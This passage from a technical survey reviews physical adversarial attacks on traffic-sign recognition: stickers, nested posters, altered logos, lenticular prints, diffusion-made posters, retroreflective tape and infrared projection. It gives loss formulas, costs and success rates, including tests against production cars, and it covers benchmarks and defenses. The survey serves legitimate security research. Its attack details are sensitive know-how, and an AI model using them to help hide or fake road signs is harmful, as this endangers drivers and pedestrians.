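The group put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 ft. YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The paper doesn't say whether one detected copy was enough for a frame to count. If it was, the rate for a single sticker could be much lower. For example, if four copies were each detected as a stop sign in 25% of frames, independently of one another, at least one would be detected in 68% of frames.

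Eykholt and colleagues call these results preliminary because they had spent less time on this attack and simulated fewer changes of view. They found it more sensitive than the hiding attack to the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement. The low threshold also made the attack easier, because a box that only just passed at 0.1 would fail at the default of 0.25. The test shows that a printed pattern can produce a false stop sign indoors at short range, but these conditions are far from those of a roadside attack.

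### Hidden layers and realistic backgrounds

Zhao and colleagues wanted their hiding stickers to disrupt the detector's calculations before the final layer. Their program processes two copies of the same scene, one with a clean stop sign and one with stickers on it. In selected hidden layers, it takes the part of the feature map that covers the sign and averages the output of each filter. A layer with 256 filters thus gives 256 numbers per scene. After scaling, these form a list $v$ for the clean sign and $v'$ for the altered one. The loss is

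$$\alpha\,C^{box}+\beta\,p(\text{stop sign})+\frac{c}{\sum|v-v'|^2},$$

where $C^{box}$ is the box confidence, $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $c=0.1$.

The first two terms lower the detector's output for the sign. The third shrinks as the difference between the two lists grows, but at a slowing rate. It falls from 0.2 to 0.1 when the squared difference grows from 0.5 to 1, but only to 0.07 when the squared difference reaches 1.5. The optimization therefore first pushes the features away from those of a normal sign and then mainly lowers the output.

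The group also changed the scenes in which the optimization places the sign. They had noticed that detectors use a sign's surroundings, so they collected suitable backgrounds with an image search. If a photograph already contained a stop sign, the program replaced it with the altered one at the same size and angle. It estimated the angle from the proportions of the box around the original sign, so a box half as wide as it was high gave an angle of 60 degrees. If the photograph showed only a road, the program placed the sign beside it.

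The realistic scenes helped more than the hidden-layer term added to the loss. In tests on YOLO v3 from straight ahead at 5 to 25 m, the scenes raised the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign from 31% to 53%, and the hidden-layer term raised it to 60%. On Faster R-CNN, realistic scenes raised it from 43% to 67%.

In the physical tests, YOLO v3 missed an altered sign on a pole in 92.4% of indoor frames but only 53% of outdoor ones. Without the pole, the outdoor rate rose to 76.6%. A stop sign held up in a laboratory is therefore easier to attack than one at a junction, which may help explain why the rates in the 2018 test fell outdoors.

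Zhao and colleagues found that printers reproduced dull colors more accurately than vivid ones, so they capped the saturation of every pixel, a simpler method than using the non-printability score. They chose the sticker size by experiment. In simulated views, stickers covering 20% of the sign hid it about 90% of the time, and those covering 25% hid it about 97% of the time. The physical stickers covered between 20% and 25%.

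### A pattern inside a pattern

YOLO v3 searches for objects on three grids, one each for large, medium and small objects, and a detection on any of them is enough for the appearing attack to succeed. Zhao and colleagues always attacked the finest grid, with 52 by 52 cells, because its detections depend on few pixels and so are the easiest to fake.

A poster that looks small from far away soon becomes too large for that grid as the car approaches. The group's solution was a nested pattern, in which the whole poster works at long range and only its center works at short range. If the center is a third as wide as the poster, it looks as large from 5 m as the whole poster does from 15 m. Each step of the optimization changes the pattern $X$ according to its size $S$ in the simulated picture:

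$$X_{i+1}=\mathrm{Clip}\begin{cases}X_i+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), & S\le S_{thres}\\ X_i+\epsilon\,M_{center}\,\mathrm{sign}(g), & S>S_{thres}\end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $M_{center}$ is a mask that permits changes only in the center, and Clip keeps the pixel values valid. Gradients from distant views can change the whole poster, while those from close views can change only the center. The center is therefore optimized for both distances, and the outer part only for long range.

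The loss depends on which cell contains the center of the poster, and the program recalculates this for every view:

$$1-C^{box}_{N}+\beta\sum_j|p_{N,j}-y_j|^2 .$$

$N$ is the position in the detector's output that corresponds to that cell. The first term shrinks as the confidence of the box there rises. The second compares each label's probability $p_{N,j}$ with its desired value $y_j$, which is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for everything else. The hiding loss isn't tied to one position, because a box anywhere on the sign could reveal it.

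The group printed the pattern as a poster 60 cm wide. In videos filmed as the camera approached it from 25 m to about 1 m, YOLO v3 reported a stop sign in 88% of 1,894 indoor frames and 91.7% of 1,788 outdoor frames. The longer range and consistent rates make this much stronger evidence than the 2018 test. Zhao and colleagues did not test a poster without nesting, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from nesting.

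### Distance, angle, light and speed

Zhao and colleagues filmed the hiding stickers from four angles and at distances of 5 to 25 m, on a sunny day and a cloudy one. YOLO v3 missed the sign in 89% of the frames at 20 to 25 m, compared with 70% at 10 to 15 m. It also missed the sign more often from the side, in 83% of the frames at 60 degrees compared with 60% from straight ahead.

Unlike the 2018 study, this one includes figures for a clean sign. YOLO v3 missed the clean sign in about 15% of frames at 20 to 25 m and under 1% at 10 to 15 m, averaged over the four angles. At 60 degrees, it missed the sign in about 9% of frames. These misses account for only a small part of the attack's success in the group's own tests.

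The appearing poster worked best up close. On the cloudy day, it succeeded in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 m from every angle, and its success rate from straight ahead stayed above 80% out to 25 m. On the sunny day, the rate fell quickly beyond 15 m, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to reflections.

They also varied the look of the hiding stickers, using designs such as a clock, a butterfly shape or letters. Most styles hid the sign in 53% to 88% of outdoor frames across the two detectors. The exception was a red sticker meant to blend in with the sign. It hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 97% of indoor frames but only 30% of outdoor frames. The group suspects the sticker looked too much like the sign's own background.

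In the driving test, a phone inside a car recorded the sign or poster from 25 m away until the car had passed it or turned left at a crossroad. The hiding stickers worked in 72% of the frames on the straight road and 60% at the crossroad at 30 km/h (19 mph), and in 75% and 64% at 6 km/h. The appearing poster worked in 76% of the frames on the straight road and 78% at the crossroad at 30 km/h, and in 63% and 81% at 6 km/h. The paper's conclusion gives a success rate above 72% at 30 km/h, but the rate for hiding at the crossroad was 60%.

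Speed made little difference to hiding in this test. A car at 30 km/h covers 25 m in three seconds, which gives 90 frames at 30 frames per second, and the paper does not report the number of runs. The differences of a few percentage points could therefore easily come from chance.

### Transfer to other detectors

Zhao and colleagues ran the videos through other detectors to measure transfer. "The other model" in the table is Faster R-CNN for patterns computed against YOLO v3, and YOLO v3 for patterns computed against Faster R-CNN. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN to also outline each object.

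| Attack and place | The other model | SSD | R-FCN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, from Faster R-CNN, indoors | 98.7% | 90.7% | 91% | 85.7% |
| Hiding, from Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 76.8% | 78% | 72% | 58% |
| Hiding, from YOLO v3, indoors | 21% | 71.6% | 52.6% | 49.7% |
| Hiding, from YOLO v3, outdoors | 10% | 46% | 19.2% | 9% |
| Appearing, from YOLO v3, indoors | 51.8% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
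| Appearing, from YOLO v3, outdoors | 48.2% | 8.4% | 47.4% | 56.2% |

Outdoors, the YOLO v3 patterns hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 9% of the frames but produced a false one in 56.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes them harder to hide and easier to invent.

That sensitivity seems to depend on the scene. Against SSD, R-FCN and Mask R-CNN, the YOLO v3 hiding attack was weaker outdoors than indoors, while the appearing attack was stronger. A likely explanation is that the detectors had learned to associate stop signs with streets, but the indoor and outdoor videos also differed in other ways.

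The hiding rates for these models also lack a clean-sign comparison. This matters most for SSD, which could detect the clean sign only within 15 m, so the group cut the SSD videos to about 12.5 m.

### An independent test from the roadside

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) retested both hiding attacks in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They reimplemented the 2018 method because its code was not available to them, and printed sign images shared by Zhao's group. When they filmed the YOLO v2 stickers as in the original outdoor test, they measured a success rate of 61.0%, close to the original 63.5%.

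They then filmed along the direction of travel, with the sign at the side of the road, and recorded at least 400 frames in each distance range. The table shows how often the detectors found the sign, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Distance | Clean sign, YOLO v2 | 2018 method, YOLO v2 | Clean sign, YOLO v3 | Zhao's pattern, YOLO v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 93.7% |
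| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 90.4% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 80.1% | 38.2% |

Wang and colleagues report overall success rates of 71.2% on YOLO v2 and 53.1% on YOLO v3, averaged over ranges out to 45 m. Most of these successes come from distances where the detectors also miss clean signs. By the same measure, YOLO v2 misses clean signs 66% of the time and YOLO v3 misses them 44% of the time. The stickers made a clear difference to YOLO v2 only within 10 m, and Zhao's pattern made a clear difference to YOLO v3 mainly at 20 to 25 m.

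The results for Zhao's patterns are hard to reconcile with the original ones. At 10 to 15 m, YOLO v3 missed the sign in 70% of the frames in the first study and in none in the second. A third pattern, which Zhao's group computed against Faster R-CNN, did not hide the sign from another version of that detector at any distance up to 40 m. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pattern transferred poorly between the two versions. Differences in printing or camera position may also have contributed, but an attack that depends so heavily on such details is much less reliable than the 2019 rates suggest.

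Wang and colleagues fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator to find out whether a car would run the stop sign. The simulated car tracked the sign from frame to frame and planned its braking accordingly. It never crossed the stop line in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. At 30 mph it needed about 15 m to brake, and it had usually detected the sign before it got that close. However, the simulator dropped detections at random. A real sticker tends to cause the same error in many consecutive frames, which would make the car more likely to lose track of the sign.

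Wang and colleagues then optimized new stickers for the distances at which the car still had time to brake. With these, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 88.0% of the frames at 10 to 15 m, up from 23.8%, and the simulated car crossed the stop line in all ten runs at 25 mph.

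## Logos, adverts, lenticular prints and reflective materials

The posters that Zhao and colleagues used to make YOLO v3 detect stop signs looked odd enough for a passer-by to notice. An attacker could instead start from something people expect to see beside a road, such as a company logo. They could also use a material that looks normal to people but different to a camera, because of the camera's position, the light it can sense or the headlights next to it.

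### Logos and blank panels classified as signs

A sign classifier assigns a sign label to any picture, including one that shows no sign. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) exploited this in *DARTS* with an "out-of-distribution attack", which starts from a picture unlike those in the training data, such as a logo. The weakness normally does little harm, because the classifier usually has low confidence in its label for a logo and the label changes from frame to frame, so a car can discard it. The attack alters the picture so that the classifier consistently assigns it one label with high confidence.

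The group's software first locates signs by shape. It blurs the frame slightly, marks the edges and looks for circles with the Hough transform. For each edge pixel, the transform adds a vote to every point that could be the center of a circle passing through that pixel. The center of a real circle gets a vote from each of the circle's edge pixels, so it stands out. The software crops the frame to each circle, resizes the crop to 32 by 32 pixels and passes it to a classifier that recognizes 43 German signs.

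A round logo gets through the first stage without any attack, so the perturbation only has to fool the classifier.

The perturbation $\delta$ minimizes

$$\frac{c}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}F\big(\tau_i(x+M\cdot\delta)\big)+\max\big(\|\delta\|_p,\,L\big),\qquad F(x)=\max\Big(\max_{j\neq T}\phi_j(x)-\phi_T(x),\,-K\Big).$$

The first part is an average over $B$ random views $\tau_i$, as in EOT, and $M$ is the mask. The number $\phi_j$ is the classifier's raw score for label $j$, and $T$ is the target label. If the target scores 8 and the best other label scores 5, $F$ is −3. A large $K$ makes the optimization keep widening that lead. Shrinking the change below the constant $L$ brings no further reward, because a very faint change might not survive printing.

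The group altered each of seven logos to target 20 different labels, producing 140 pictures. The classifier gave the target label to 85.7% of these pictures and to 65.1% of their randomly tilted, resized and brightened versions. For 440 altered pictures of real signs, the rates were 54.3% and 36.7%. The attack may work more often on logos because it doesn't have to overcome a confident, correct classification.

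They also started from blank round panels in blue, orange or white. The optimization could use any colors on these panels, but only inside a shape such as a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!".

For the drive-by test, they picked two designs of each kind that had done well in simulation. They printed the designs 30 inches wide and put them on a pole, 2 m above the ground. They drove toward them from about 25 m away at 16 km/h (10 mph) and ran the software on every fifth frame, or about 34 frames per run. The attack success rates below are percentages of the frames in which the software located the sign.

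| Starting picture | Classifier attacked, average of two designs | Second classifier, best design |
|---|---|---|
| Logo | 52.5% | 32.7% |
| Blank panel | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Real sign | 92.8% | 96.7% |

Sitawarin and colleagues claim success rates above 90% for out-of-distribution attacks, which is true of the panels but not of the logos. They suspect that one of the logos had a difficult target label. Logos are the more worrying case because they are so common, but the table covers only two designs of each kind, so it is weak evidence about logos in general.

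In the digital test, the attacks usually did not transfer to the second classifier, which had a different structure but the same training data. It gave the target label to only 14.3% of the altered logos and 3.3% of the altered panels. Its high drive-by rates are for whichever design worked best on it, and an attacker with no access to the classifier could not know which one that was.

Pavlitska and colleagues describe a 2019 follow-up in which Morgulis and colleagues improved the random views and produced perturbations that look like gray shadows on speed limit signs.

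### Lenticular prints

*DARTS* also describes a lenticular sign, which needs no perturbation. Lenticular printing is used for postcards whose picture changes when you tilt them. The printer cuts two pictures into thin strips and alternates them behind a sheet of narrow lenses, with two strips under each lens. Each lens sends the light from its two strips in different directions. An attacker could use this to show the driver a harmless picture or the correct sign while the camera, at a different height, records another sign.

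The camera records an ordinary picture of a real sign, so the attack works without any knowledge of the model, and a more accurate classifier would be no harder to fool.

The attack depends entirely on the angle between the driver's line of sight and the camera's. If $O$ is the full viewing angle of the lens, Sitawarin and colleagues require

$$\frac{O}{4}\le|\theta_1-\theta_2|\le\frac{O}{2}.$$

Their lenses had a viewing angle of about 50 degrees, so the two lines of sight had to differ by 12.5 to 25 degrees. They tested three prints indoors with a phone 1.9 m away, at heights of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5 m. Each print showed one sign from the highest position and another from the two lower ones. The software labelled all nine photographs as the visible sign, with a confidence of 1.0.

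That test doesn't carry over to a road. A 12.5-degree difference in viewing angle requires the eyes and the camera to be 0.42 m apart at a distance of 1.9 m from the sign, 2.2 m apart at 10 m and 5.5 m apart at 25 m. In a car, a camera behind the windshield is usually less than a meter from the driver's eyes. Even a full meter produces that difference only within about 4.5 m of the sign, which is too late to matter. A smaller difference might be enough near the angle where the picture changes, but the viewing angle changes as the car approaches. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest mounting the sign at the driver's eye level, which keeps the driver's viewing angle constant but does not move the camera farther from the driver.

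### Posters from a text-to-image model

DiffSign, a successor to the 2018 logo attack, targets full detectors (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). It makes posters with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into a picture matching a text prompt. A detector reports the posters as stop signs or speed limit signs, though people should take them for street art or advertising. One example is a stop sign with a painted ghost in place of the word STOP.

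The attack leaves the image model's weights alone and searches for better inputs to it:

1. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the prompt.
2. The program pastes the picture into a road scene with random changes of view. If the detector, YOLO v5, already finds the target sign in the picture, the program first crops to that part, so that the attack doesn't drift into the background.
3. It computes a loss from the detector's output and from the content of the picture.
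4. It adjusts the starting noise and a text input that steers the image model, then repeats.

The loss is

$$1-\cos\big(E_i(X),E_t(\rho_m)\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|C_f|}\sum_{s\in C_f}\max\big(0,\,\tau-s\big)^2 .$$

The second term makes the picture detectable. $C_f$ contains the target-label scores $s$ of the boxes that best match the poster's position, and $\tau$ is the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a box scoring 0.3 adds 0.04 to the average and one scoring 0.6 adds nothing. Once all these boxes pass the threshold, only the first term changes the picture.

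The first term makes the picture look harmless. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, converts the picture $X$ and a shortened prompt $\rho_m$ into lists of numbers, and the cosine between them measures how well the picture matches the prompt. The shortened prompt contains only the harmless part, such as the ghost, so a picture scores worse if it starts to look like an ordinary stop sign again.

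In simulated scenes, removing the detection term cut the attack success rate for stop signs to 0.9% of pictures. Removing the CLIP term raised it slightly above the full method's rate, to 88.6%, but the pictures then often contained the word STOP.

Ma and colleagues also removed one feature of the stop sign at a time. Without the word "STOP", YOLO v5 still detected a stop sign in 82% of the pictures, but only 19% of people's answers identified one. Without the octagonal shape, the figures were 62% for YOLO v5 and 35% for people. The attack works because people depend on the lettering more than the detector does.

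This also limits how harmless the posters can look, because shape and color help the detector. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the DiffSign pictures for real signs, and 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12% for the poster by Zhao and colleagues.

#### Outdoor tests and production cars

For the outdoor tests, the group printed posters 60 cm wide and filmed them at several angles, from 30 m away to close up. The table gives the share of all frames in which YOLO v5 reported the target sign. Lux is a unit for the amount of light falling on a surface.

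| Light | "Stop sign" poster | "Speed limit 5" poster |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, about 18,000 lux | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night, about 80 lux | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The stop-sign poster also fooled six detectors that the group had not attacked. Filmed from straight ahead on a sunny day, it succeeded in 64% of frames with YOLO v4, 81% with YOLO v11 and 94% to 100% with the other four. It transferred much better than Zhao's poster did in Ma's simulated scenes, where Zhao's fooled YOLO v3 in 98.6% of pictures but each of the seven other detectors in at most 20.4%. Transfer still varied with the conditions, as DETR, whose design differs from the YOLO family's, reported a stop sign in 99% of the outdoor frames but only 42% of the simulated pictures.

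An earlier text-to-image method serves as a control for DiffSign because it used the same prompts without guidance from a detector. Its pictures succeeded in 15.3% of simulated cases, averaged over eight detectors, compared with 82.7% for DiffSign, so a strange picture of a stop sign is not enough by itself to fool detectors reliably.

The group then drove two unnamed production cars past posters for a 5 km/h limit and a "Children Crossing" sign. They made ten passes in each setting, with the poster either in front of the car or off to the side. The car's display showed the false sign in 97% of the passes. One car could not recognize stop signs, so the group did not test the stop-sign poster on either car.

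The 97% is the share of passes in which the car recognized the sign at least once, not the share of frames. Spatial memorization, in which a car keeps a recognized sign in memory, helps this kind of attack because a brief detection can have a lasting effect. To stop a remembered sign from counting in the next pass, the group moved the car away after every pass and made sure its memory was clear.

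This is strong evidence that the posters can make a real car display a false sign, but weaker evidence of why. The method makes its speed limit posters by replacing the number on a real sign, for instance with a robot. The cars might also have displayed a false sign for a similar poster that nobody had optimized, but the paper reports no such test on them. It tested braking only in a simulator, where the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs but never for Zhao's poster, which the detector recognized too late.

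### Patches that respond to headlights

Road signs have a retroreflective coating of tiny glass beads or prisms that sends light back to where it came from, so they look bright to a driver sitting just above the headlights. An ordinary surface would scatter the light in many directions, and a mirror would reflect it away at the angle at which it arrived.

A patch of reflective material can match the sign's color by day but return a different amount of light at night. In *WIP* (2024), Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues used this difference to hide a stop sign from YOLOv3-tiny, a small detector, by putting red reflective tape on the red part of the sign. Their program divided a photograph of the sign into 50 cells, simulated white reflections in different combinations of cells, and looked for the combination that lowered the detector's confidence most. The program needed the detector's confidence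 scores but not its weights.

They then put the tape on a real 30-inch sign and lit it with a motorcycle headlight in the dark. The percentages below are consistent with 20 photographs per position, the number they took in the digital test.

| Camera position | Sign missed with patches | Sign missed without patches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m, straight on | 50% | 0% |
| 5 m, straight on | 90% | 15% |
| 7 m, straight on | 50% | 45% |
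| 5 m, 30 degrees to one side | 65% | 0% |
| 5 m, 30 degrees to the other side | 35% | 0% |

The patches clearly worked at 5 m. At 7 m they made almost no difference, since 50% and 45% of 20 photographs differ by only one photograph. The group had optimized the placement on a single photograph from 5 m, which probably explains part of the weaker result at 7 m. They had also set the headlight level with the center of the sign and aimed it straight at the sign. A car's low beams sit lower and point at the road, so they would put less light on the tape.

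The full study by Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), *Trapped by Their Own Light*, replaced the white rectangles with a physical simulation of four materials that cost $80 to $724 per square meter. A patch of 45 square inches, the paper's example size for a speed limit sign, would cost about $2 to $21. The study reports a success rate of at least 93.4% at 35 m in simulation and at least 60% against two production cars, a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan E-Note. The car tests matter more because they show that the effect doesn't depend on the favorable lighting of the first experiment.

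People rated how unnatural the signs looked on a five-point scale. The patched signs scored 2.04, compared with 1.81 for unaltered signs and at least 3.69 for signs with earlier kinds of adversarial patch.

Tsuruoka and colleagues also propose a defense that uses two polarizing filters, one on the headlight and one on the camera. A polarizing filter passes light that vibrates in one direction and blocks light that vibrates at right angles to it. A suitable pair can weaken light returning from the prisms while letting through more of the light scattered by other surfaces. They report that the filters stopped at least 75% of attacks with prism-based patches on stop signs and speed limit signs. The defense takes no computing time, but the carmaker has to change both the headlights and the camera. Modern signs use prisms too, so the filters might make genuine signs look darker at night.

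Fluorescent ink gives the attacker more control over timing. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes a pattern in this ink that appears when the attacker shines invisible ultraviolet light on the sign.

### Near-infrared patterns

Camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond visible red. Many consumer cameras have a filter that blocks it. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, say that the cameras in most modern cars, including the Tesla Model 3, often lack this filter because it adds cost and makes cameras less useful in the dark. Their attack works only on cameras without the filter.

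One attack shines an infrared lamp through overhead-projector film printed with dark squares to project the pattern onto the sign. The equipment costs less than $50 and fits in a 10 by 10 by 20 cm box. Nothing touches the sign, and a person nearby sees no change.

To simulate the effect, they model each color channel $c$ of the camera image as

$$IR_c=VIS_c+\rho_c\,VIS_r ,$$

where $VIS_c$ is its value without the lamp and $VIS_r$ is the value of the red channel. The factor $\rho_c$ is largest for red, so the lamp shifts the sign's colors, except where the dark squares block it. The factor also shrinks as the surroundings get brighter.

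The program looks for a good set of squares by trial and error. With 192 squares, it replaces 96 at a time with random new ones at first and one at a time by the end. It keeps a change only if the classifier's probabilities move closer to the attacker's goal. For physical tests, it averages over random views and uses up to 2,500 queries, which takes about four minutes.

Zimmer and colleagues used a camera without an infrared filter and placed the lamp 2 m from the sign. They drove toward the sign from 30 m away and measured the success rate over all cropped frames.

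| Goal | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit classified as the lowest limit | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit classified as the highest limit | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign classified as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 79.8% | 85.7% |

In their stationary tests, the group checked that the model still classified the sign correctly when the lamp lit it without a pattern, so the errors in those tests came from the pattern and not from the extra light alone.

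Daylight is the main limit on the attack. The stationary tests took place at about 1,000 lux, and the group reports clearly visible patterns only up to 1,100 lux, but Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day. In Zimmer's simulations with German signs, the success rate for the lowest speed limit fell from 96.1% at 10 lux to about 41% at 4,000 lux. With this lamp, the attack is suited to dusk, night or deep shade.

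Zimmer and colleagues argue that an attacker needs no access to the car's own model because the patterns transfer. In digital tests, between 56% and 77% of patterns computed for one classifier also fooled another. But those tests counted any wrong label as a success, so they do not show that an attacker could choose the label on an unknown model. The group also did not test a production car, so their work does not establish how many cameras on the road would record the pattern.

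### What each method requires

| Method | What the attacker puts in place | Knowledge of the model | Camera position | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered logo or panel | A new object by the road | Weights of the target or a similar model | Tested within 25 m | Enough to see the object |
| Lenticular print | A special sign | None | At least 12.5 degrees from the driver's line of sight | Enough to see the sign |
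| Text-to-image poster | A new object by the road | Weights of a similar model | Tested within 30 m, at several angles | Day or night, though the stop-sign poster is weaker at night |
| Retroreflective patches | Patches on a real sign | Confidence scores | Close to the headlights | Darkness and headlights |
| Near-infrared pattern | A lamp and film near a real sign | Label probabilities | Tested within 30 m, without an infrared filter | Dim surroundings |

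Logos and posters leave official signs untouched, so inspecting the signs would not reveal the attack. However, they can only add a false sign. To hide an existing sign or change how it is classified, the attacker has to stick something on it or aim a light at it.

The infrared lamp needs power and careful alignment with the sign. Laser and projector attacks also need equipment nearby, and Tsuruoka and colleagues put the attacker's maximum distance at 25 m for an infrared laser. With any of these light sources, the attacker can switch the light on for one car and then off again. Retroreflective patches need no attention once they are in place, but they affect every susceptible car that passes with its headlights on. They are also easy to find at night because they light up for an inspector holding a flashlight near eye level.

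## GTSRB, LISA and Mapillary as test data

A drive-by test covers one or two signs on one road. Using a collection of photographs, researchers can add a pattern by computer and test it on thousands of signs. The 2017 classifiers used images from GTSRB and LISA. Newer work on detectors often uses collections from Mapillary, a platform where people upload street photographs.

### Cropped signs and street scenes

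GTSRB comes from a competition at a 2011 conference on neural networks. The competition's website, *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, describes the task as giving each image one label. Each image contains exactly one sign with a border of about 5 pixels, according to FMI Data Index's *The German Traffic Sign Benchmark*. That leaves almost no street for a detector to search, so the images suit classifiers. Some of the 43 classes have many more images than others.

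LISA contains American street scenes with a box around each sign, so it could in principle be used for detection, but it is small. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) count 7,855 signs in 47 classes, an average of 167 per class, with far fewer in the rare classes. Attack studies have mostly cropped the signs and trained classifiers on them.

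Ertler and colleagues built a dataset for detectors. They chose photographs from all continents, in cities and in the countryside, and kept the locations far apart. Annotators then drew a box around every sign whose shorter side was longer than 10 pixels. The table combines the group's figures with the image sizes that Pavlitska and colleagues give for the two older datasets.

| | GTSRB | LISA | Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset |
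|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Germany | United States | Worldwide |
| Content | Cropped signs | Street scenes | Street scenes |
| Images | Over 50,000 | 6,610 | 100,000, of which 52,453 fully labeled |
| Sign classes | 43 | 47 | 313 |
| Image size | 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels | 640 × 480 to 1024 × 522 pixels | 1 to over 16 megapixels |
| Several images of the same sign | Yes | Yes | Not in the fully labeled part |

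The fully labeled Mapillary images contain 257,543 boxed signs. The annotators marked a third of these (85,122) as impossible to classify, for instance because they were too small or mostly hidden, and only 82,724 have one of the 313 labels.

Small signs are also hard to find. Ertler and colleagues trained a version of Faster R-CNN to locate signs without classifying them. Its average precision was 93.7% for signs larger than 96 by 96 pixels and 74.0% for those smaller than 32 by 32. When they shrank the photographs from at most 4,000 pixels on the longer side to 2,048, average precision for small signs fell to 56.6%. Tests on GTSRB don't measure this weakness because its signs are already cropped.

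Mapillary signs are harder to classify than GTSRB signs, even as crops. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) merged many datasets into one with 454 classes, then left out one source at a time during training and tested models on it. ResNet50, a common classifier, got 94.9% of GTSRB signs right without training on any German images, and 85.0% of Mapillary signs right without training on that dataset. All 19 models did worse on Mapillary than on GTSRB, probably in part because Mapillary has more classes.

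### The same sign in training and test images

A dataset made from sequences can contain many nearly identical pictures of one physical sign. Suppose each sign appears in ten frames, and a program randomly assigns 80% of all frames to training and 20% to testing. The chance that all ten frames of a sign end up in the test set is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. Almost every test image therefore has a near-copy among the training images. A classifier can do well on such a test by memorizing a scratch on the sign or the tree behind it, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how well it classifies signs it has never seen.

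To avoid this, researchers have to split the data by sign instead of by frame. Ertler and colleagues added nearby views of the same signs only around their training images, so the extra views could not leak into the test set. Zhao, Qi and colleagues kept each photograph in their merged dataset together with its computer-altered copies, but this alone doesn't keep two frames of the same sign together. Their tests on left-out sources avoid the problem.

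Repeated images of one sign also add little evidence about an attack, as with the neighboring video frames in the ShapeShifter test.

Testing a pattern on the same sign it was computed on is fair if the claim is only about that sign, because an attacker can photograph a sign before making a sticker for it. A claim that the same sticker design works on every stop sign in a city has to be tested on signs that were not used to compute the pattern.

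### How REAP fits a patch to a photographed sign

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for that second kind of attack. It adds patches to 14,651 real signs in 8,433 photographs from Mapillary Vistas, another street-scene collection. Vistas includes each sign's exact outline, which the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset lacks, but not its type. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset to label the signs, and corrected its errors partly by hand.

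The benchmark has two versions. The main one has the 100 most common sign classes, while REAP-S has 11 classes based on shape and size, such as "octagon" or "small diamond". Each REAP-S class has an assumed physical size from American road standards, such as a width of 36 inches for a stop sign, which lets the group specify patches in inches. The true sizes are unknown because the photographs come from many countries.

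The program finds the position and tilt of each sign from its outline:

1. It smooths the outline by taking the smallest convex shape around it, which repairs small gaps where a branch or pole covers the edge.
2. It fits an ellipse, or a polygon if the ellipse fits badly.
3. It picks four reference points, such as four corners of an octagon, and computes the perspective transform that maps a flat drawing of the sign onto them.

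The same transform then places the patch on the sign at the right slant. Triangular signs have only three corners, so they get a simpler transform without perspective. The group checked all the reference points by eye.

The program also matches the light. It changes each brightness value $P$ in the patch to

$$P'=\alpha P+\beta,\qquad \beta=q_{20},\quad \alpha=q_{80}-q_{20},$$

where $q_{20}$ and $q_{80}$ are the 20th and 80th percentiles of the pixel values on the photographed sign. If these are 0.1 and 0.4 on a sign at dusk, black in the patch becomes 0.1 and white becomes 0.4. Without this step, the sign would carry a patch with far more contrast than a print could have in that light.

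Hingun and colleagues tested the rendering on 44 pairs of photographs, showing 11 real signs in four scenes with and without a printed patch. They rendered the patch on the clean photograph and compared it with the printed patch in the other photograph. The typical error in corner position was 1.13, presumably in pixels, compared with 1.72 when they only shifted and scaled the patch. The typical color error was 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 of 255 brightness levels.

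This color error is fairly large, though small compared with the contrast between black and white. One likely cause is that the formula uses the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for red, green and blue, so it can't reproduce a printer's color shifts. The group did not report whether detectors made the same mistakes on the photographed and rendered patches, which would have been a more direct check of the benchmark.

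### Success rates on real and synthetic signs

Hingun and colleagues trained three detectors, Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO, on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset and then attacked them. Using the detectors' weights, they computed one patch per class from 5 photographs in the main version and 50 in REAP-S, and tested it on the remaining signs of that class. The RP2 and DPatch methods worked about equally well, so they mainly report results for DPatch.

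They count an attack as successful if the detector misses the sign or mislabels it. As in the 2017 RP2 tests, they calculate the success rate only over signs that the model recognized without the pattern.

For comparison, they made a synthetic benchmark like those in earlier papers, pasting one clean drawing of each sign, randomly rotated, onto street photographs. They chose the confidence thresholds so that each detector missed about as many clean signs in the synthetic scenes as in REAP-S. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the 11 classes.

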